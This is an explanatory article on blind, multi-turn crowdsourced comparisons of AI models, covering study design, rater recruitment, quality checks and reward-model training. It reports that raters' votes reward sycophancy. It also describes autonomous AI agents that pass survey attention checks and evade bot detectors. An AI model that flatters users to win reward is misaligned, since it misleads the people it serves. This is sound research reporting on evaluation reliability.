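# Blind comparison of AI model responses in multi-turn crowdsourced studies: design, raters' justifications and reliability

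## What raters do in a blind comparison study

In a blind comparison study of AI models, people talk with two or more models without knowing which is which, then say which responses they prefer. These people are called raters (some papers say annotators or participants). In crowdsourced studies, they are members of the public. Some studies pay them through a recruitment platform such as Prolific, while Chatbot Arena, since renamed Arena, lets any visitor to its website vote. Developers use the votes to rank and train AI models.

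In a multi-turn study, the rater exchanges several messages with the models before voting. A round is one message from the rater and the response or responses to it. A comparison is one judgement between two or more responses that the rater sees together. In some studies a comparison covers a single round, and in others a whole conversation.

### One session of HUMAINE

HUMAINE is an ongoing study that Prolific runs on its own platform. The rater starts a session by picking a subject. According to Prolific's launch post, *HUMAINE* (2025), the instructions begin with "Choose ANY topic, problem, or question" and call for something relevant to the rater's work, studies, hobbies or daily life.

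*Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes the rest of the session. The rater sees two columns, "Model A" and "Model B", and a single box to type in. Each message goes to both models at once (a synchronised conversation), and the two responses stream side by side, so the rater can also see which model is quicker. The rater reads both and writes the next message. The voting options stay locked for the first three rounds, and the median conversation lasted six rounds.

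Then come five questions, each with the same three possible answers: Model A, Model B or a tie. Four of them concern separate qualities:

- core task performance and reasoning, meaning how well the model did the job and whether its thinking was sound;
- communication style and presentation, which takes in tone, personality and level of detail;
- interaction fluidity and adaptiveness, or how smoothly the model kept up with the rater;
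- trust, ethics and safety.

In the last question, the rater picks an overall winner. The session takes about 15 minutes, and at Prolific's rate of £9 an hour the rater earns a little over £2.

The four qualities came out of a pilot. Petrova and colleagues had 514 people, a sample representative of the US population, do six everyday tasks such as planning a week's meals or following up a job application. Each person used a different model for each task and scored the experience on 30 scales. The researchers then ran a factor analysis, a method for finding scales that rise and fall together and so may reflect a single underlying impression. They started from a theory with five factors, but it failed. The estimated correlation between "task effectiveness" and "reasoning" was 1.006, above the maximum possible value of 1 and a sign that people's scores did not separate the two. Four factors worked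 better. Raters answer four questions instead of thirty partly because they would have given the same opinion again on many of the thirty.

Most raters ask for information when they can choose the topic. GPT-4.1 later classified 71.5% of the conversations as information seeking, 10.5% as personal advice and only 2.4% as technical assistance. Health was the most common subject, at 12.9%, ahead of sport, technology and cooking. Prolific justifies letting raters choose by arguing that people give more expert feedback on subjects they know. The high share of information seeking is somewhat at odds with this argument, since people who ask for information often lack it. The session also doesn't require raters to check any facts.

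### The size of the study and who runs it

The published study covers 28 models and 23,404 raters in the UK and the US. Petrova and colleagues count 119,890 judgements, but each comparison yields five, so raters made about 24,000 comparisons, or about one each.

HUMAINE has since grown. According to Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, by June 2026 the current run included 51 models and 23,707 people and had produced 50,769 decisive votes, in which the rater named an overall winner instead of a tie. That is an average of just over two per person, but the votes were unevenly spread. In Prolific's analysis of 48,864 of them, 9,681 raters had made two or more comparisons and only 2,386 had made five or more. The study therefore has very little data on how most individual raters judge.

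As of late November 2026, this was the newest general report on HUMAINE that Prolific's research group had listed. The group now also runs HUMAINE Health, which compares the public's judgements of AI health advice with checks by practising clinicians.

Prolific sells access to the raters it studies. Prolific's *What is your pricing?* lists a fee of 42.857% for companies and one third for universities and non-profits, on top of the raters' rewards. Its page for AI developers advertises evaluations and "alignment and preference data", and presents HUMAINE alongside them. Prolific's *Beyond Technical Evals* names AI labs and model creators, who are also its customers, among the leaderboard's intended readers. Arena also sells comparison tests to companies. Its annualised revenue reached about $100 million within roughly eight months of starting to do so, according to Lambert's *Lecture 8*, part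 of a course on training language models.

Petrova, Gordon and Blindow all work at Prolific, which gains if labs conclude that votes from carefully recruited people are worth paying for. This is a reason to scrutinize the interpretation more than the counts. Prolific has published the votes, so anyone can refit the ranking, but it withholds the conversations to keep developers from fitting their models to them. Outsiders therefore can't read the responses to judge whether the winning model deserved to win.

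### Two uses for the votes

People measured things by comparing them in pairs long before AI. In 1927, the psychologist Louis Thurstone published his law of comparative judgement, which turns choices between two items into positions on a scale. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the model now named after them in 1952, but the mathematician Ernst Zermelo had already worked it out for chess in 1928 (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023, *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model*).

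The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a strength and derives the chance that one beats another from the difference between their strengths. To rank AI models, researchers treat each model as a competitor and each vote as a match, then sort the models by strength to produce a leaderboard. HUMAINE also adjusts for ties and for groups of raters, but it still condenses tens of thousands of votes into a short list of numbers.

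Training starts from the same votes and goes somewhere else. Its purpose is to improve a model on tasks where nobody can mark the answer right or wrong, such as writing a poem or finding a kind tone. Lambert gives the reason for using comparisons here: judging is far easier than writing, so a person who could not produce a good poem can still pick the better of two. Developers take a prompt $x$, the response $y_w$ that the rater chose and the response $y_l$ that the rater rejected. They then fit a reward model, which is a second AI model $r$ that assigns a number to any response, so that

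$$P(y_w \text{ preferred to } y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l))}}$$

This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with responses as the competitors. If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted chance that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If their rewards differ by 1, the predicted chance that a rater prefers the one with the higher reward is 73%, and if they differ by 2, it is 88%. The developers fit $r$ by adjusting it to make the predicted probability of the raters' actual choices as high as possible. They then have the language model write new responses, score them with $r$, and adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

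A strength in a ranking describes an AI model's average performance on whatever its raters happened to ask, whereas a reward describes a single response. Developers rely on rewards mostly for responses that no rater has seen.

### Reliability and validity

Two terms from measurement theory help describe what can go wrong in either use. Reliability is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated, whether with the same raters or others. Validity is the degree to which it measures what it is meant to measure. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) links reliability to random errors, which change from one repetition to the next, and validity to systematic errors, which push the result in the same direction every time.

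A measurement can be reliable without being valid. Suppose that a hundred raters compare two responses to the question of what 350 °F is in Celsius. One response gives only the figure 177 °C, and the other gives 190 °C with a friendly note about fan ovens. Ninety raters choose the friendly one, and the same ninety choose it again when they see the pair a month later. The result is a reliable and valid measure of which response people like, but it is not a valid measure of which is correct, because the right figure is 177. Increasing the number of raters from a hundred to ten thousand would reduce the margin of error on that 90% from about six percentage points to about 0.6, but it would not make the result a valid measure of correctness.

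The example also shows that votes can be valid only for a particular purpose. *Position* (2025), a paper on evaluating generative AI as a social science problem, argues that researchers must re-examine validity whenever they use a measuring instrument in a new context. Using leaderboard votes to train a model puts them in a new context.

A ranking depends on differences between models. If raters favor friendly responses and all the models are about equally friendly, this preference largely cancels out. A ranking does need matches that connect the models. Hamilton and colleagues explain that in the plain Bradley-Terry model, the estimated strengths stay finite only if, however one divides the competitors into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. A ranking meant to represent the public's opinion also needs raters who give their own opinions and who resemble the public,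 which is why HUMAINE recruits by age, ethnicity and political affiliation.

Developers who collect comparisons for training often want raters to follow written guidance rather than their own taste, because they want the model to follow a specification. For InstructGPT, an early model trained on human preferences, OpenAI gave raters pages of guidance on how to rank responses for helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness. Lambert describes such guidance as the specification that actually shapes the labels.

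Training a reward model also requires the text of the responses, because a record that Model A won isn't enough. The prompts have to cover the work that the finished model will do. A collection like HUMAINE's, with 2.4% technical assistance, would provide little relevant data for a model meant to give technical help. Each HUMAINE vote also applies to a whole conversation of about six rounds, so a developer would have to decide which of the responses led to the vote.

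Systematic error is the most serious difference. A reward model combines everything that influenced the raters, including tone, length and screen layout, into one number, and developers then optimise hard against that number, as Lambert points out. If the votes are even slightly biased, training pushes the language model towards whatever the bias favours.

Prolific found a bias of this sort in HUMAINE. It had an AI judge score the conversations for sycophancy, which is agreement or flattery whether or not the user has earned it. After adjusting for each model's general strength, Prolific calculated that one standard deviation of extra sycophancy raised the odds of winning by about 12%. It then removed the estimated effects of sycophancy, length and unfounded confidence from the leaderboard. The new ranking correlated with the old one at 0.99, so these effects barely changed the order of the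 models.

If a developer trained a model on the votes, each small step towards flattery would earn slightly more reward. If every lab did this, all the models would become more flattering together, and the leaderboard would not change, because it shows only how they compare with each other. Prolific therefore warns developers against using HUMAINE as a training target.

The 12% figure depends on what an AI judge counted as sycophancy. A general drift toward sycophancy is a plausible inference from that figure but has not been demonstrated. Prolific does not report any reward model trained on these votes. The models in the run also show no such drift so far, with a correlation of about 0.01 between sycophancy and order of debut.

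## Recruiting raters and checking their work

Researchers find raters mainly by opening a website to anyone, recruiting from a paid research panel, or hiring workers through a data-labelling firm.

Chatbot Arena's voters are anonymous and get free use of the models instead of pay. Petrova and colleagues, whose company has a rival leaderboard, object that these voters select themselves and don't represent the public. The objection is hard to dispute. Without knowing the voters' ages or backgrounds, nobody can correct for an excess of, say, young programmers. One advantage of Arena's approach is that voters have no financial reason to rush.

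Prolific's raters belong to a panel, a standing pool of people who have signed up to take part in studies for money. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, put the active pool at about 102,000 people in the US, 53,500 in the UK and 12,800 in Canada. Prolific says new members come off a waiting list and complete more than 50 verification steps before they can join a study. It also records details such as each member's age, ethnicity, education and first language, so researchers can choose whom to invite. Researchers often pay a fixed sum per task, so a rater who finishes sooner earns more per hour. For example, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing How Annotators Think*, paid $3 for a tutorial and ten comparisons.

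Meta used a data-labelling firm for Community Alignment, a collection of 233,319 comparisons that Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*. The 3,603 raters lived in the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and earned between $28 and $90 an hour depending on their country and education, while HUMAINE paid £9. The median rater made 67 comparisons, against about one per person in HUMAINE, so researchers can learn far more about each person's taste, but from far fewer people. Because labelling workers often have to follow a client's rubric, Meta told the raters to give only their own opinion and ignore what the company might value.

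### Quotas and what they leave out

A panel's members don't mirror the population, so researchers set quotas. They decide in advance how many people they want from each group and stop admitting people to a group once it is full. HUMAINE has 22 groups, or strata. Six are age bands (three each in the US and the UK), eight are ethnic groups (four in each country), and eight are political affiliations (three in the US and five in the UK). Each stratum yielded between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. One person can belong to three strata (Hispanic, aged 18 to 34 and a Democrat, for instance), so these totals add up to well over the study's 24,000 comparisons.

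Strata of similar size give small groups enough votes to show whether their preferences differ. They also over-represent those groups, so Prolific reweights to the census. Each quota covers only one characteristic, so filling the over-55 stratum doesn't determine how many of its members vote Labour. HUMAINE has no quota for education.

For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues recruited 1,500 people through Prolific in late 2023, paying them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. For the UK and the US, they used samples matched to simplified census figures for age, ethnicity and gender, though the final samples differed somewhat from the census. Prolific offered no matched samples for other countries, and its members outside the UK and the US were mostly in Europe and North America. The researchers therefore ran 33 separate country studies,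 with quotas that gave each world region a similar number of places, and balanced the genders where they could. PRISM covers people born in 75 countries, but its raters are still disproportionately white, Western and educated.

They also all speak English. A quota can't correct for this, because people outside the pool can't fill it. Community Alignment's raters chatted with the models in five languages but still needed some English, because Meta wrote the instructions in English and wanted written reasons that its auditors could read. Zhang, Milli and colleagues suspect this requirement made it harder to recruit less educated people outside the English-speaking world, and they gave up on balancing the sample by education. Raters over 55 had so much trouble with the software that they needed help by video call.

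Demographic quotas don't account for the habits panel members share, and many members have a lot of practice at taking studies. Sehgal and colleagues examined the records of 408 Prolific members and found 712,930 submissions over about three years, an average of roughly 1,750 each. They were probably more active than most members, because the researchers selected experienced members who used ChatGPT every week. But weekly ChatGPT use is common on the panel, at about 63% in a broader survey.

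HUMAINE's raters could also take part more than once. Prolific let them join once for each stratum they fitted, with full pay each time, and again in later batches with new pairs of models. Repeat votes from one person provide less information about the public than the same number of votes from different people.

### Checks on effort

The easiest check is to screen people before the session by their approval rate, the share of their past submissions that researchers accepted. De Langis and colleagues admitted only panel members with a rate of at least 95%. This screen can't exclude many people, because researchers rarely reject work. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, researchers approved 99.7% of ordinary submissions.

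Training tasks catch people who misunderstand the job. Community Alignment's raters first completed ten tasks in the same format as the real ones, and some of these were attention tests. In one test, the prompt asked for a school science essay, but only one of the four responses was an essay, and the others were a recipe, a joke and a text about booking a Mediterranean cruise. Meta removed anyone who failed two tests. Since tests made up 9.4% of the training tasks, a rater saw about one on average, so this rule probably removed few people by itself.

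Raters trained in groups of 500, and a group could start the real work only once it had passed 85% of its tests. This standard is loose because someone who clicks at random picks the right response a quarter of the time. A group would pass even with a fifth of its members clicking at random, if the rest made no mistakes.

Attention tests of this kind catch people who read nothing, but not people who read only the first few lines. De Langis and colleagues studied partial reading by blurring the text, so that 300 Prolific raters had to move the mouse over the words to reveal them. Raters were more likely to skip the later parts of responses. The researchers excluded comparisons in which the rater had uncovered less than 10% of the words, but these made up only 1.9% of all comparisons.

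Researchers can also show the same response twice, once under each label. An attentive rater should call a tie, and a stated preference suggests that the rater is guessing or feels obliged to choose. A rater who picks at random among the two labels and a tie would still pass one time in three, so each rater would need several of these items.

Raters have to do more work when a study audits their written reasons. In Community Alignment's main phase, raters had to explain 28% of their choices, and trained auditors graded a sample of the explanations as high, medium or low quality. Meta removed people who repeatedly gave poor reasons, pasted them in or seemed to have used AI to write them. Across all its checks, it removed more than 350 people, about one for every ten in the finished dataset.

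HUMAINE relied on live monitoring by GPT-4o-mini, a small language model that flagged one-word replies, repetitive pasted text, jumps between unrelated topics and attempts to game the system in raters' messages. Raters received advice on how to do better, and Prolific removed them after three warnings. This happened to fewer than 1.6% of the sample. The low figure is good evidence that raters typed sensible messages, but it only weakly supports the conclusion that they judged carefully, because a rater could write sensible messages for six rounds, skim the responses and vote at random without triggering a warning.

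### AI-written answers and automated respondents

Paid raters can now pass many of these checks by having a chatbot do the work. In *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) estimated that 33–46% of workers used a language model for a summarising task on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), an older marketplace for small online jobs. They based the estimate on keystroke records and a text classifier. Summarising is unusually easy to delegate, so the figure doesn't apply to comparisons.

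*The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) describes an agent, built on OpenAI's o4-mini model, that answers surveys without human involvement. The agent was given a random demographic profile for each survey. It kept its answers consistent with its earlier ones and typed them one key at a time, with plausible typos. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention-check trials, so researchers can't rely on standard attention checks to tell people from software.

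The experiment didn't measure how often software takes part in real studies. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that passing one survey is far easier than maintaining a credible account on a panel that tracks devices and behaviour over time. One of them works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but later measurements mostly support their argument.

For *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) recruited 5,200 respondents from ten platforms. They detected AI agents in 11–16% of responses on MTurk and at most 1% on every other platform. Prolific funded the study and supplied the detector. Westwood, who turned down an invitation to collaborate, told Retraction Watch (*Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, 2026) that nobody can verify the results while outside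 researchers lack access to the detector.

*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) found similar results without using Prolific's detector. The study tried 12 tests on AI agents and on 211 people who took the survey in person, then kept the five that caught many agents and very few people. One was an instruction in transparent text, which software can read but people can't see. Of 200 Prolific members, 6.0% failed at least one of the five tests, compared with 2.4% of the people tested in person, but the difference was not statistically significant. On MTurk, which stopped taking new customers in July 2026, 41.0% failed at least one.

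The same researchers had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of the tests, and it escaped detection. Running it cost $6.23 per survey, and each survey paid $1. A HUMAINE session pays a little over £2, which wouldn't cover that cost either, but cost will become less of a deterrent as AI gets cheaper. Robinson writes in *The Bots Have Arrived* that CloudResearch, a rival panel, already reports fully autonomous agents on its platforms.

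More often, a real person takes the study and gets help from a chatbot. Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded keystrokes in three Prolific studies with 928 participants in mid-2025. About 9% submitted text they had apparently not typed.

Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, found a similar rate that summer with a survey about drones. They flagged 8% of 50 Prolific members and 83.7% of 49 MTurk workers for admitting they used AI or for copying and pasting in a way that suggested it, although everyone had an approval rate above 98%. When they asked another 50 Prolific members not to use AI, they detected no use, but a fall from four people to none could easily be chance. When they blocked copy and paste for a group on MTurk, at least 27.5% still seemed to use AI, and 29.4% gave useless answers,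 such as "yes" to an open question.

Sehgal and colleagues observed AI use more directly, by matching the ChatGPT histories that 408 Prolific members had donated to the members' submissions by time. ChatGPT had contributed to 1.00% of the submissions, with no detectable rise between December 2022 and February 2026. Although 68% of the members had used it at least once, 21 people accounted for 64% of the cases.

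The rate is probably lower than the keystroke studies' 8% or 9% partly because it covers every kind of task, while those studies required people to write. It may also be an underestimate, since 76.5% of the members regularly used other chatbots whose histories the study didn't have. Researchers paid for 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, including all 60 where the instructions visibly banned AI and the researcher had made a decision, so a high approval rate doesn't show that someone works without AI.

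Prolific has offered an automated check for AI-written answers since May 2025. It monitors more than 15 behaviours, including pasting and switching tabs, but only on open-ended questions. In Sehgal and colleagues' data, about half of the assisted submissions involved ratings, choices or other closed answers. A vote between Model A and Model B is also a closed answer, so this check would not cover a vote that a rater got by pasting both responses into a chatbot. In February 2026, Prolific added a bot check that covers all question types, but it is meant to detect automated environments, not people using a chatbot in a second window. Sehgal and colleagues recommend tracking members across studies because a few of them do most of the cheating.

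If only 1% of votes came from chatbots, they would hardly change a ranking. The higher rates in studies that required writing suggest that justifications are more likely than votes to come from chatbots.

### What filtering costs

Every test for cheating also flags some honest people, and when cheating is rare, they can outnumber the cheats. Suppose 10 of 1,000 submissions involve AI and a test catches all 10. If it also wrongly flags 2.4% of the rest, the rate that Zhang, Walatka and colleagues measured for their five tests combined, it removes about 24 honest people. Some of the tests they rejected wrongly flagged more than 16% of the people tested in person.

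Prolific reports that its check for AI-written answers had a precision of 98.7% in its own testing, the share of flags that were correct, and a false-positive rate of 0.6%. Precision falls when cheating is rarer. If 1% of submissions involved AI, the same false-positive rate would give a precision of 63% at best. The bot check wrongly flagged none of 124 surveys completed by humans, but that sample is too small to rule out a false-positive rate of around 2%.

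Removing sincere raters by mistake does the most damage when they have unusual preferences. HUMAINE's monitor flags one-word messages and jumps from topic to topic, but some people really do use chatbots that way. A sincere rater who writes poor English may also look careless to an auditor. Prolific removed so few people that its overall ranking would barely change even if every removal were a mistake. Meta removed a much larger share from Community Alignment, whose purpose is to capture how widely people's preferences vary. Publishing the removed raters' votes, labeled as removed, would let others check whether those raters preferred different responses.

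## How a comparison runs over several rounds

In the first round, every model answers the same message, so the responses are easy to compare. By the second round, the models have given different answers, and the rater's next message has to follow on from one or more of them. Researchers handle this in several ways, and what a vote measures depends on the method.

A rater might write, "I have £3,000 saved. What should I do with it?" Model A answers in two sentences, recommending an easy-access savings account. Model B writes a page about emergency funds, debts, pensions and two kinds of ISA (a tax-free account in the UK).

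### One message to both models

HUMAINE uses a synchronised conversation, so the rater's next message goes to both models and each continues from its own earlier response. Suppose model B described two ISAs, model A mentioned none, and the rater asks, "Which of those two ISAs would suit me?" A has to guess which two the rater means, and will probably look worse than B for reasons that have little to do with its knowledge of savings. If the rater instead writes, "Can you go into more detail?", the message suits A but leads B to extend an answer that was already long.

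Petrova and colleagues chose this design so that raters would compare how the models handle "identical conversational contexts". But only the rater's messages are identical. After six rounds, A and B have each written six responses, and A's may have little in common with B's.

It's unclear how often this matters. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) tested models on real multi-round conversations with and without the full history. Many follow-ups contained enough information for a model to answer without seeing its own earlier responses, and a GPT-5 judge often rated responses written with less history about as good. "What if I need the money next year?" is such a follow-up, and it is fair to both models. So the ISA question probably makes the problem look worse than it usually is.

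A message that both models can answer may still favour one of them. If only B has already said how large an emergency fund should be, a rater who asks about it gets new information from A, while B may have to repeat itself. Raters who notice this might stick to general questions that fit both responses, which would make the conversation less like ordinary use. Prolific could count how many follow-ups refer to only one response, but outsiders can't see the conversations.

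### Keeping the winner of the first round

PRISM avoids mismatched follow-ups by dropping all but one model after the first round. The rater's opening message goes to four models drawn at random from 21, and the rater scores each response on a slider. A model that fails or takes more than 30 seconds drops out, so some raters see fewer than four responses. The highest-scoring model stays for the rest of the conversation, with ties broken at random. In each later round, the rater scores two responses from that model, which differ because the model generates text partly at random.

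Kirk and colleagues asked each rater to hold six conversations and suggested varying the length between two and ten rounds. The conversations averaged 3.4 rounds, and the most common length was two, the minimum. In total, the raters held 8,011 conversations and scored 68,371 responses.

In the savings example, suppose the rater gives B a score of 80 and A a score of 55. Model A is now out. The rater asks about ISAs and gets two relevant and rather similar responses from B. By the fourth round, the rater may be tired of B's long answers and wish they had kept A. They can give B lower scores, but PRISM has no way to record that A would have done better. (The real gap between A and B would have been smaller, because PRISM told its models to keep to about 50 words, partly to stop length from swaying raters.)

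First-round scores compare different models, while later scores compare two responses from the same model, the one the rater picked as best. Kirk and colleagues found that average scores rose after the first round and that the range of scores within a round narrowed. They expected both changes, since raters were now scoring two similar responses from a model they liked. The rise therefore isn't evidence that models improve as a conversation goes on.

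In PRISM, 56% of the scores come from rounds after the first. The dataset has 27,172 rounds, of which 8,011 are first rounds. The other 19,161 have two scores each, which makes 38,322 later scores.

Pooling the two kinds of score can distort a ranking badly. Suppose that model C gets 90 from half its raters and 30 from the other half, while model D gets 60 from everyone. Both average 60 in the first round. Only the raters who gave C a 90 keep it, and if each of them scores it four more times at 90, C's pooled average is

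$$\frac{90 + 30 + 4 \times 90}{6} = 80$$

Model D's pooled average is still 60 no matter how many raters keep it. C's pooled average includes each rater who liked C five times and each rater who disliked it once.

Kirk and colleagues used only the first round to rank the models. Zhang, Milli and colleagues also used only first rounds to test whether models could learn varied preferences from PRISM. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026), a study of how people's requests develop over a conversation, analysed only the human messages from 7,463 PRISM conversations.

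The later scores may still be useful for training reward models, which often have to compare responses from the same language model, as raters do in PRISM's later rounds. But because the two responses are so similar, each comparison probably provides less information than one from the first round.

### Choosing at every round

The rater can also pick a response in every round and continue from it. Anthropic collected its early training data this way, as Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) describe in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. The rater saw two responses, from the same model or from different ones, and chose one "with which to proceed". A typical conversation included about four comparisons.

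The follow-up now always fits, because both responses in the next round build on the same history. But a model may not have written the earlier responses in that history. If the rater picks B's page on savings, A must respond next as though it had written that page. A's second response then shows how well it continues B's work, which someone using A alone would never see. If A picks up B's style from the shared history, the models may also look more alike than they are.

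Raters' early choices also affect which comparisons come later. Anthropic ran two collections with nearly the same interface. In one, raters asked for help and picked the more helpful response, while in the other they tried to provoke harmful behaviour and picked the more harmful response. Conversations therefore tended to get better in the first and worse in the second. Bai and colleagues believe this difference made it harder to train a model that was both helpful and harmless. They recommend that anyone who wants a harmless model mainly have raters pick the response that moves the conversation in a good direction. One likely reason for the difficulty in training is that a conversation that always continues from the worse response contains few examples of what should happen after a good refusal.

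A rater's choice determines how the conversation continues even when the preference is weak. Anthropic's raters could mark how strong their preference was, and the researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest marking, but those conversations had already continued from the chosen response.

Community Alignment also collects a choice in every round. The rater picks from four responses, and a conversation lasts two to four rounds. All four responses come from a single model prompted to vary them, so the choices can't be used to rank models. According to the dataset's codebook, about 83,000 of the 90,256 conversations have a recorded choice in the second round, 49,000 in the third and 31,000 in the fourth.

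About 69% of the conversations opened with a prompt the researchers had prepared, and at least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 such prompts. After the first round, raters always wrote their own messages. Readers can therefore use the dataset to compare how a group of people judged the same opening responses, but the conversations differ after that.

The codebook lists the response that the rater preferred in each round, but it has no field for the response that the next round continued from. Anyone who trains on the later rounds needs to find out first which response that was, because a message such as "Tell me more about the second option" may make sense after only one of the four responses.

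### Separate conversations and outside judges

In another design, the rater talks to A, then to B, and compares them afterwards, so each model gets follow-ups written for it alone. In the savings example, the rater might ask A which account pays the most and how quickly they could withdraw the money, and reach a decision after three rounds. With B, the same rater might ask about ISAs, then about shares, then about whether to pay more into a pension. The rater must then compare a conversation about savings accounts with one about investing. The rater also starts the second conversation having just learned something about savings, although researchers can balance this out by varying which model comes first.

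Petrova and colleagues rejected separate conversations for this reason. In their example, one model gives a brief factual answer and another writes an expansive tutorial, which would lead the rater to ask them different questions. They warn that such conversations may diverge until a fair comparison is impossible.

When raters hold a separate conversation with each model, the conversations drift apart, which makes any single comparison hard to interpret. If a study assigns models to raters at random, much of the effect of drift averages out over many raters, but the study needs more of them. The models also cause some of the drift. If one model's short answers get people to ask about what they actually need, that counts in its favour, and a synchronised conversation, in which both models receive the same messages, may hide it. Separate conversations come closer to showing which model would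 serve someone better in ordinary use, while synchronised ones are better suited to testing which model responds better to a given series of messages.

Researchers can also have people score one model at a time and compare the averages, as Prolific did in the pilot for HUMAINE. Smith, Hsu and colleagues (2022) found in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* that such scores depended heavily on the day they were collected, perhaps because different people were working. They therefore had to test all their models at the same time to compare them fairly.

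Finally, researchers can show finished transcripts to people who took no part in the conversations. In a method called Acute-Eval, each rater reads two conversations, one with each model, and says which model is better. This saves work because researchers can reuse old transcripts when they compare a new model with earlier ones. But an outsider doesn't know what the person in the conversation wanted. Someone reading the savings transcripts might admire B's thoroughness when the person with £3,000 only wanted the name of an account. In a cheaper variant called self-chat, a model talks to itself, so there is no user whose needs it could meet.

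### Judging each round or the whole conversation

Smith and colleagues ran the most direct comparison of these methods, though the chatbots they used are now very old. US crowdworkers made small talk while playing a character, always opened with "Hi!" and stopped after six messages on each side. The researchers compared BlenderBot, a chatbot with 2.7 billion parameters, with three variants. One had no minimum response length and so wrote shorter responses, one was much smaller, and one had no training on dialogue.

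The table shows the share of comparisons that BlenderBot won on the question of which chatbot people would prefer for a long conversation. For the two methods in which people saw one model at a time, the researchers calculated this share from randomly drawn pairs of scores.

| BlenderBot against | Choice at every round | Outsiders compare whole conversations | One model at a time, each response scored | One model at a time, whole conversation scored |
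|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variant with shorter responses | 74% | 77% | 55% | 58% |
| Smaller variant | 49% | 56% | 59% | 60% |
| Variant without dialogue training | 93% | 70% | 64% | 71% |

Choosing at every round worked best for exposing the variant without dialogue training, which often wrote things that made little sense in context. Smith and colleagues suggest that these lapses are more obvious to someone in the middle of a conversation than to someone reading it later. Side-by-side methods were much better at separating long responses from short ones. The results for the smaller variant are too close together to conclude much from, since each figure for choosing at every round is based on about 40 conversations.

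The 93% is partly due to how Smith and colleagues counted. They ignored the first round and counted each conversation as a win for the model chosen in most of the remaining five. Counting majorities exaggerates a lead. A model with an 80% chance of winning each round would win most of five rounds about 94% of the time, if the rounds were independent. When they counted every choice separately, BlenderBot won 80% against the variant without dialogue training and 63% against the one with shorter responses. By this count, choosing at every round still shows a larger lead than judging whole conversations in the first case, but a much smaller one in the second.

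The experiment is hard to apply to current studies for two reasons. First, the people who chose at every round were taking part in the conversation, while those who compared whole conversations were outsiders, so the experiment can't separate the effect of judging the whole conversation from the effect of not taking part in it. Second, it didn't include a synchronised conversation with one vote at the end, the design HUMAINE uses.

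The researchers also treated a method as better if it gave BlenderBot a higher win rate, because they expected BlenderBot to be the better model. This is reasonable when the other model produces nonsense, but much less convincing when the models differ in response length. A method that produces a larger win for longer responses may simply be more affected by people's preference for length.

Whole-conversation judgements may also give too much weight to the most recent rounds. When Smith and colleagues had people score every response and then the conversation, scores from later rounds predicted the final score better than scores from early rounds. They suggest this is a recency effect. If HUMAINE's raters show the same effect, a vote after six rounds may mostly reflect the last two or three. But the early rounds in Smith and colleagues' experiment were largely greetings, which give people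 little to judge. HUMAINE's raters open with a real question, so the effect could well be weaker there.

Newer work hasn't settled which method is best. Much like Smith and colleagues, *Calibrating LLM Judges for Human and AI Conversations* (2026) says that comparing whole dialogues can expose differences that emerge over several rounds, but that no protocol holds up in every case. *InterMT* (2025), a dataset of conversations that mix text and images, includes human judgements of both individual rounds and whole conversations. Collecting both costs more but lets researchers check whether they agree. Smith and colleagues tried combining votes from the two methods after the fact, but the result was a compromise that gave BlenderBot only 69% against the variant without dialogue training.

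In *TIDES* (2026), an AI judge's preference reversed when the texts covered more rounds. Claude Opus 4.6 compared group conversations written by an ordinary model and by a version with extra training. It preferred the version with extra training in 72.5% of comparisons when each text covered one round, but the ordinary model in 67.5% when each covered five. The extra training used only single rounds, and errors built up when the model had to continue from its own text, which may explain the reversal. Opus also disagreed with the human evaluators overall, so people might not have shown the same reversal.

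### What a few rounds leave out

Most of the conversations in these studies last between two and six rounds. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Versus Human-Authored Responses in Role-Play Dialogues* (2025) had participants choose between a human-written and an AI-written response in each of 23 rounds of a dialogue. The share who preferred the AI's response was 5% in round 12, 11% in round 15 and 68% in round 19. The result can therefore depend heavily on which rounds people judge, and a six-round study would have missed all three of these. There was no significant trend over the dialogue, so the study doesn't show that AI responses get worse with length.

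Petrova and colleagues acknowledge that HUMAINE's short conversations can't show whether a model keeps a consistent personality or gets worse over a long dialogue. Longer sessions would help with both, but not with anything that takes weeks to become apparent. The rater with £3,000 votes a few minutes after getting the advice, before opening an account or needing the money back. The rater also can't tell whether B's long answers, which seemed generous at first, would become tiresome by the twentieth conversation.

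HUMAINE's returning raters get a new pair of models each time, so their repeat visits don't show how a person's opinion of one model changes with use. To measure that, researchers would have to ask the same people about the same models again.

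## Hiding model names and choosing which responses to compare

Researchers hide the models' names so that raters judge the responses and not the reputations of the companies behind them. A rater who pays for ChatGPT may expect it to win, and one who distrusts Chinese companies may mark down a DeepSeek answer that they would have praised under another name. Raters who see only "Model A" and "Model B" can't act on these beliefs unless they work out which model is which.

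### How beliefs about the source change a choice

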